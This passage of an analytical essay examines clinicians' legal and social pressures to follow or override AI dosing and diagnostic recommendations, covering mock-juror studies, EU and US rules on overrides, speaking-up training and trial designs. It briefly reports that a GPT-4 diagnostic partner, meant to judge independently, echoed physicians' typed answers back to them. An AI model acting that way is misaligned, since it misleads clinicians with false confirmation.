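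The participants also had less information than a real jury would. Nobody told them what 4,500 milligrams might do to a patient. In a trial, an expert for the family would presumably explain this, and a dose that sounded personalized in the story could start to sound reckless. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they left out expert testimony, but they point out that jurors would hear from experts on both sides.

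German courts rely more on court-appointed experts, so the later experiment also tested 248 German physicians. They rated accepting standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. Their ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice did not differ significantly. They were also about as comfortable with a colleague who accepted nonstandard advice as with one who accepted standard advice. Medical training therefore doesn't seem to remove the preference for following AI, at least among physicians at academic hospitals judging a short written case.

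### Radiologists who disagreed with a correct AI

The evidence for the nurse's argument is stronger in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and his colleagues ran with more than 1,300 members of the public and published in NEJM AI. In one of the two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the patient sued. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the bleeding, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

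Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed. Compared with having no AI, disagreeing with it therefore raised the share by almost 20 percentage points, while agreeing with it lowered the share by only about six. The nurse would be right that a family could use the AI's advice against the team, but wrong to imply that following the AI offers much protection, since half the participants still blamed a radiologist who had made the same mistake as the AI.

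When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan also reduced the share siding with the patient, from a half to a third. Bernstein says that people who know AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. A defence lawyer would certainly want the jury to know how often the AI is wrong.

The same group's newer experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If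 the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 11 to 33 points.

The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the extra reading did not help the patient, but it may have made his disagreement look carefully considered. Similarly, the physicians in the sepsis simulation examined the patient and prescribed a dose before they saw the AI's, and a record of that earlier dose could help them in court. Even so, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes the legal incentive much as the nurse did: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

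The evidence for the nurse's argument differs from the situation she warned about in the most important respect, because it comes from cases where clinicians were wrong to reject the AI. In both radiology experiments, the AI had found a real bleed when the radiologist disagreed with it. In the chemotherapy experiments, the patient was harmed after the physician rejected the AI's advice, which Tobia and colleagues describe as correct. None of these experiments included the situation she warned about, in which a physician rightly refuses a dangerous recommendation and is sued because the patient dies anyway.

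### Weighing blame against the chance of harm

The mock-juror experiments all begin after someone has been harmed. A physician deciding what to do also has to consider how likely harm is. If everyone who is harmed sues, her legal risk is

chance of harm × chance of being found liable if harm occurs

The stroke experiment gives a rough figure for the second term. Participants blamed the radiologist about 75% of the time when he had disagreed with the AI and 50% when he had agreed, a ratio of 1.5. On those figures, following the AI is legally safer only if harm is less than 1.5 times as likely as it would be if the clinician disagreed with it.

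Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of serious harm if the physician refuses an extreme dose and a 50% chance if she allows it (both figures are invented). Her legal risk is 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% if she refuses and 0.50 × 0.50 = 25% if she allows it, so giving in to the nurse would be a mistake even if she cared only about lawsuits.

The answer changes if the recommendation is only slightly bad. If following it raised the chance of harm from 20% to 25%, the physician's risk of legal blame would be 12.5% for following the AI and still 15% for refusing. She would protect herself by giving the patient slightly worse treatment. The nurse's argument is most dangerous in these cases, and a physician is also least likely to be certain in them that the AI is wrong.

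The ratio of 1.5 is probably too high for a justified refusal, because the family would struggle to prove that refusing a bad dose caused the harm. It could also be too low if the patient or jury is unusually impressed by AI. Tobia and colleagues also argue, without calculating a ratio, that if a physician is confident the advice will hurt the patient, a high enough chance of harm could and should outweigh the legal benefit of accepting it.

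### No settled answer from the courts

According to NHS Resolution, English courts have not yet clarified the standard for care that involves AI, and claims about AI in clinical practice are still fairly new. The 2026 chemotherapy paper also cites a shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for using invented ones. The UnitedHealth lawsuit won't provide a negligence precedent, because its remaining claims are for breach of contract. Many malpractice cases settle before trial, so a clear precedent could take years. In the meantime, predictions about juries matter because both sides use them to decide what a settlement is worth.

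Many clinicians expect to be blamed whatever they do. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations in which British clinicians used a mock AI tool with actors playing patients. Both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The paper warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing blame for decisions that developers and hospitals made. The Medical Protection Society has similarly warned that doctors could face claims over an AI tool's mistakes unless the liability rules change (eWeek, *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, 2026).

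This is bad news for clinicians, but it also answers the nurse's argument. If the physician will be blamed either way, following the AI won't protect her, so she may as well choose the treatment she thinks is best. NHS Resolution's guidance also suggests that her personal legal risk is smaller than the nurse implied, at least in England. NHS Resolution expects patients to bring claims against the NHS organization far more often than against the AI's developer, and its schemes cover negligence by staff who use AI to treat NHS patients.

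NHS Resolution advises clinicians to record how they considered an AI's output and why they followed or overrode it. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that documenting acceptance or rejection could affect liability. The worry is understandable, but if the system stores its recommendations automatically, a physician who writes nothing leaves out her reasons without hiding the disagreement. A note that the patient's lungs were at risk, or that the dose was eight times the usual one, is likely to help her more than no note.

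All ten physicians in that study also had the opposite worry, that relying on AI without thinking critically could count as negligence. The nurse made the same argument to the physicians who had accepted the unsafe dose. Both arguments are partly true, so neither gives a physician a reason to change her mind until she has worked out whether the dose is safe.

### The European duty to allow an override

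Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. The Act also requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laws rarely mention automation bias by name, and by doing so the Act recognizes that people may not think to override an output even when they can.

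The Act is law, but these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. Software that recommends drug doses would probably fall into the later group as a medical device.

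Even then, Article 14 would do little to counter the nurse's argument. The physicians in the simulation could already stop the dose, and two of them chose not to after a colleague objected. Article 14 doesn't settle who is liable if an override turns out badly, and a system can fully comply with it even if the people around the system discourage anyone from refusing its recommendations.

### An American bill to protect clinicians who override AI

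The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would address some of that discouragement, but it is only a proposal. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. LegiScan's bill page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), listed no later action as of August 2026.

The bill would require hospitals, health insurers and other employers to let clinicians override an AI output when they judge it appropriate for the patient. Employers would have to train staff in how and when to do so, and set up a committee to review the use of AI, with at least as many non-managers as managers. They could not punish a clinician for a permitted override, such as by dismissal, a worse schedule or a poor performance review. Fines could reach $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeated one.

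These rules could have helped some of the nurses who reported pressure at work. A nurse who feared discipline for skipping a blood test could cite a legal right, if the decision was within her scope of practice. The effect on a target like naviHealth's is less clear because, although the bill covers clinicians who work for insurers, an employer could claim that it was disciplining someone for her average results rather than for any particular override.

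In a statement published in Capitol Releases, Mary Turner, president of National Nurses United, supports the bill because it would let nurses override predictions that conflict with their clinical knowledge. The case for this is strong when the clinician has information that the AI lacks, such as the presence of a dialysis catheter that only someone examining the patient would find. Punishing clinicians for overriding the AI in such cases would undermine the reason for keeping them in charge, which is to catch its mistakes.

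The bill would not protect her from the family, though. It restricts employers from sharing data about an individual clinician's overrides, except in malpractice and negligence cases, so a lawyer could still use the record of a refusal against her. The exception is reasonable, since a patient harmed by a careless refusal should be able to prove it, but it leaves the nurse's legal argument unchanged.

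The main objection to the bill is that it also protects clinicians who refuse good advice. The section that creates the right to override relies on the clinician's own judgement at the time, and doesn't require that judgement to be correct or even reasonable. In the sepsis simulation, physicians wanted to stop 29% of the safe recommendations. A nurse who repeatedly dismissed correct sepsis alerts could claim the same protection as a nurse who caught a dangerous alert. The limits on sharing override data might also make it harder for a hospital to notice the pattern of dismissals.

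Malpractice law would still deter some bad refusals, but only after a patient had been hurt. A better version of the bill might protect any override made in good faith with a brief clinical reason, while letting independent reviewers examine each clinician's overrides and acceptances together. Clinicians would then have less to fear from a single disagreement with the AI, and a hospital could still retrain someone who was usually wrong. Reviewers would need to examine acceptances as closely as overrides, because otherwise agreeing with the AI would remain the easiest way to avoid scrutiny.

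## Trials of training and procedures that might strengthen resistance

A law against punishing overrides would remove one reason to give in, but a physician who half believes the AI could still yield to a persuasive colleague. A hospital could also change what she knows about the system, whom she can consult, or when she sees its advice. Researchers have tested how some of these measures affect behaviour, but have tested others only for their effect on attitudes.

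### A short briefing on the AI system

Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and the law could have prevented the two changes of mind in their simulation, but they did not test this. The idea is that a physician who has already heard a good answer to an argument doesn't have to invent one at the bedside. If the nurse points out that the AI has seen thousands of patients, the physician can remember that its developers tested it only on old records.

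However, the physicians in the simulation already knew that nobody had evaluated the tool on new patients, and two of them still gave in. Additional general training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician reports that physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. A briefing on one system's known weaknesses might work better than a general warning, because a physician who knows that a model does badly in patients on dialysis, for example, knows when to be suspicious.

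The legal part would be the hardest to write honestly, because a hospital can't promise staff that refusing to follow the AI is legally safe. It could still tell them that following the AI also gives them little protection.

A briefing built around the nurse's three themes could also seem more effective in a trial than it would be on a ward. A physician who is ready for a remark about thousands of patients has no prepared answer for a nurse who points at the low blood pressure on the monitor. A fair test would let the nurse use arguments that the briefing left out. It would also need about 210 physicians in each group, all of whom had first refused the dose, to show that the briefing cut the nurse's success rate from 6% to 1%.

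### Training in speaking up

Hospitals already teach staff how to object to a colleague, and a junior physician whose consultant backs the AI's dose would need that skill. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training case for anaesthetists, describes the method recommended by TeamSTEPPS, an American teamwork programme. The speaker states the problem and a solution firmly and politely. If the other person ignores her, she follows the two-challenge rule by voicing the concern again and making sure they have heard it. If that fails, she can use stronger phrases, known as CUS (I am concerned, I am uncomfortable, this is a safety issue), or go up the chain of command. Because the sequence is fixed, she doesn't have to decide under pressure whether a second objection would be rude.

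Researchers can test whether this training changes behaviour by staging a mistake and counting who objects. The results are mixed. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020) compares two studies of workshops for anaesthetists. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) found that participants spoke up more afterwards. But they had told participants to expect chances to practise speaking up, and the scores were still lower than they had hoped.

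The other study, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016), found no benefit from a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. It tested 71 practising anaesthetists in Boston, 35 of whom took the workshop before a simulated case and 36 after it. Three events in the case called for an objection, one each to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The group trained beforehand did not speak up significantly more in any of them.

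Training has worked better with people earlier in their careers. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that trainee anaesthetists taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor performed better in a simulated emergency than those given only general teamwork training. Both groups had some training, so the attention that any course brings can't explain the difference. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, also found two studies in which training improved the behaviour of interns and residents. Habits may be easier to change early in a career, or experienced anaesthetists may have had less to learn from 50 minutes of training.

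The same review lists three studies in which training increased only the number of people who felt able to speak up. A more recent example, a trial by Stutz and colleagues summarized in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, compared simulation training for 54 operating-room staff with a video for 31. Neither significantly improved knowledge of hygiene or the feeling that it was safe to speak up, but the simulation group reported more willingness to speak up. Like the answers to Hofling's questionnaire, such reports are weak evidence of what people will do.

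*A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (2024), the most informative null result, added a computer-based simulation to classroom teaching for some students at two Canadian colleges. Fifty students then faced an anaesthetist who carried on despite a falling oxygen level, much as in Violato and colleagues' earlier experiment. More of those who had used the simulation said at least one CUS phrase (17 of 22, against 13 of 26 in the control group, p = 0.052), but they were not significantly more likely to challenge the anaesthetist effectively. The simulation may have taught them the phrases without making them more ready to stop him.

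The two colleges differed far more than the two teaching methods did. At one college, 19 of 20 students challenged the anaesthetist, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. The researchers found that an instructor at the first college had students practise speaking up from the beginning of the programme. Students weren't randomly assigned to that instructor, so the gap could have other causes. Still, it's a plausible sign that years of practice make students more likely to speak up, although a single session doesn't.

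Thirty-four of the students returned for a second scene, in which a doctor repeatedly broke sterile technique. Nine of the 25 who had challenged the anaesthetist did not challenge this doctor, and three of the nine who had stayed silent did. The researchers report a significant decline in challenges (p = 0.04), but a standard paired test on those counts gives about 0.08. The mistakes in the second scene were also easier to overlook, so the result isn't good evidence that the training had worn off.

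None of these trials tested a physician defending her refusal of an AI recommendation. Training in speaking up might help her tell a consultant plainly that the recommended dose is dangerous. But if the hospital trained everyone, it could also make her refusal harder to maintain, because a nurse who wrongly supported the dose would argue for it more persistently.

### When a senior has the final say

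Raemer and colleagues' participants said a second opinion was one of the things that helped them speak up, and named uncertainty about the issue as a common obstacle. Easy access to a senior colleague should provide that second opinion and reduce the uncertainty. Festor and colleagues recommend such access for junior physicians, and suggest that some AI tools may be suitable for juniors only where senior advice is available. In their simulation, the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to be the ones who asked for help.

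The 92% success rate depends on every referred case ending safely, but the seniors in the simulation themselves stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations.

The published percentages allow a rough check. Physicians asked for help after unsafe advice in roughly 43 cases. If a senior made the final decision in all of them and rejected the advice 83% of the time, the senior would reject it in about 36 cases. The overall success rate would be 83%, the same as if nobody had asked for help.

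The success rate would rise to about 91% if a physician's own refusal stood and the senior decided only the seven or so cases in which the physician would have allowed the dose. It would also rise if the physician's doubts made the senior more careful. That seems likely, since "I'm worried about this dose" is a useful warning, and the seniors in the simulation never received one.

A senior who trusts the AI could make matters worse. If seniors rejected only half of the referred unsafe doses, the success rate would fall to about 64%, and patients would have been safer if juniors had not raised their concerns. Seniors could develop this trust through long experience with a good system, since a consultant who has approved a hundred sound recommendations may only glance at the next one.

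A hospital could guard against this, and against a senior who is himself pressing for the dose, by naming someone outside the team whom a junior can call. That person would review the patient's details before seeing the dose the AI recommends. The senior on the ward should also have to examine the patient before overriding a junior's refusal. That would sometimes delay treatment, which can do harm in septic shock.

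### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

A hospital could have physicians record their own judgement before the AI's advice appears, as in the sepsis simulation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians showed the same effect, which was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first.

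The best-documented randomized trial of whether physicians should see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers found something different. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up as a partner in diagnosis. They randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to answer first, then see the AI's answer and revise their own if they wished. In both groups, the AI also summarized where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

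Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The lower scores for judging first are little evidence about whether it protects physicians from bad advice, because the AI scored nearly 90% by itself and the paper describes no planted errors. With an AI that good, anything that makes physicians follow it more will raise their scores. The 8.9-point difference might even measure how much good advice people reject once they have committed to an answer.

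After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians who had answered first improved their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the case a second time, since no group reviewed its answers without AI. So physicians can commit to an answer and still change it for the better, at least when the correction appears on a screen and no colleague is watching.

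Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI, which was supposed to analyse each case independently, was influenced by the answers physicians typed in when they went first. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI went first. A physician who sees her own idea returned as a second opinion will become more confident without having learned anything. A simple remedy is for the software to store her answers and withhold them from the AI until it has produced its own.

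Physicians who followed the instructions and judged first also took longer, about 12 minutes per case, which was a minute and a half more than the other group. The extra time is reasonable for a hard diagnosis, but a nurse answering dozens of alerts in a shift would probably start entering any answer just to reach the next screen.

### Prompts that make clinicians check

An interface can also slow the user down when the AI is most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, is the best evidence that this can change behaviour. Some physicians saw a figure for ChatGPT's usual accuracy, which is meant to correct an exaggerated idea of what the AI can do, and a traffic light for each case, which shows where to spend effort. The others saw neither, so the trial can't show which one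 helped.

The design also favoured suspicion, because half of the recommendations contained errors. A physician who became warier of all of them would have benefited far more often than with a system that is usually right. The traffic light also didn't require anyone to stop. A hospital could require a physician to type a reason before accepting a dose far from her own, but people get used to such demands, and ticking a box does not seem to have helped Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians much.

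A warning light can also strengthen the case for an unsafe dose, because a colleague can cite a green light as a second reason to give it. Designers should base the light on something other than the AI's self-assessment and measure how often it shows green when the recommendation is bad.

Lawton and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having the AI make no recommendations. They compared six ways of using AI in simulated consultations, including tools that only point out relevant information to the clinician. If a tool highlighted the 84-year-old woman's fluid balance and chronic lung disease but gave no dose, the nurse would have no recommended dose to defend. But any benefit from a good dose recommendation would be lost, and a colleague could still argue badly from the highlighted facts.

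### The cost of being harder to persuade

Some of these measures could reduce the number of physicians who give in by making them less responsive to everyone. Suppose that physicians in a unit refuse 1,000 AI recommendations a year, 100 of them unsafe and 900 acceptable, and that a nurse questions every refusal. The nurse persuades physicians to reverse 6% of the correct refusals and 30% of the mistaken ones. A training course that halved both rates would prevent three harmful reversals, but also 135 useful ones.

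These figures are invented, and most of the 135 patients would probably do well on the physician's own dose. The course could still be worthwhile, but only if a harmful reversal is on average at least 45 times as bad as a missed correction. That may be true of an eightfold overdose, but it's hard to believe of a dose that is slightly too high.

The same trade-off appears when a hospital lets either of two physicians stop a recommendation. If each independently refused 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, the rates in the sepsis simulation, together they would block 97% of unsafe recommendations and 50% of safe ones.

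A measure is less likely to make a physician resist correct advice as well as unsafe advice if it gives her information about the case in front of her. Knowing that the AI performs poorly in dialysis patients should make her firmer only about those patients, whereas learning to repeat an objection twice makes her firmer whether she is right or wrong. Some of the obstacles named by participants in Raemer and colleagues' study, such as uncertainty and respect for experience, are also sensible reasons to listen, so training that removed them completely would do harm.

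Speaking-up programmes mostly train clinicians to raise concerns rather than receive them. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* studied volunteers who received a concern during a compulsory hospital programme, which in its standard version had clinicians practise raising one. A related study by Melanie Barlow and others found that the speaker's profession or seniority influenced how people judged a message and expected to respond to it. Physicians may therefore dismiss a good argument because it came from a nurse, or accept a bad one because it came from a consultant. Practice in receiving challenges could teach a physician to ask "what have you seen that I haven't?" before deciding whether to give way. Adam Hart would have answered by mentioning the dialysis catheter, while the scripted nurse would have had no answer.

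### A trial that would separate firmness from good judgement

To find out whether a measure makes physicians more discerning or only more stubborn, researchers would have to stage some arguments in which the colleague is right and some in which the colleague is wrong. For each case, they could randomize whether the AI recommendation is sound or unsafe, whether the colleague argues for or against it, and whether the colleague is a nurse or a consultant. Half of the physicians, also chosen at random, would have the training or use the new procedure.

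Each physician would record a dose, see the AI's dose, and say whether she would stop it. The colleague would then argue for the assigned side using facts from the patient's chart. Afterward, the physician would prescribe again, which would reveal any compromise. In some cases, the colleague would ask only a neutral question, as a control.

The colleague is right when they support a sound recommendation or oppose an unsafe one. A measure that improves judgement would reduce the share of physicians persuaded by wrong arguments without reducing the share persuaded by right ones. If both shares fell by the same amount, the measure would only have made physicians harder to persuade. Comparing how physicians respond to the nurse and to the consultant would show whether they are responding to the argument or to the person making it.

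The recommendations would have to be less extreme than those in the sepsis simulation, where so few physicians accepted an unsafe dose that a colleague's sound objection could have changed only about six physicians' decisions. If the cases were hard enough for physicians to be wrong about half the time, and the measure cut yielding to wrong arguments from 20% to 10% but left yielding to right ones at 50%, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 780 physicians with six cases each. It would take nearly 1,200 if a third of the cases had only the neutral question. Measuring whether rank changes the effect of the training would take even more physicians.

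No simulation suite could handle those numbers, so researchers could run most of the trial online, with an actor on a video call as the colleague, and repeat part of it in person to check that the results carry over. The comparison group should receive the same facts about the AI but not the measure being tested. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022) used this kind of control in *U Can't Touch This*, giving both groups information on hygiene but training only one to speak up.

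The test should also come some time after the training. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Crisis resource management improvement through intellectual questioning of authority* describes a trial that tests trainees two to four weeks after teaching them to question a superior. A hospital would want results from a longer gap, because a physician may work with a reliable system for months before it first recommends something dangerous.
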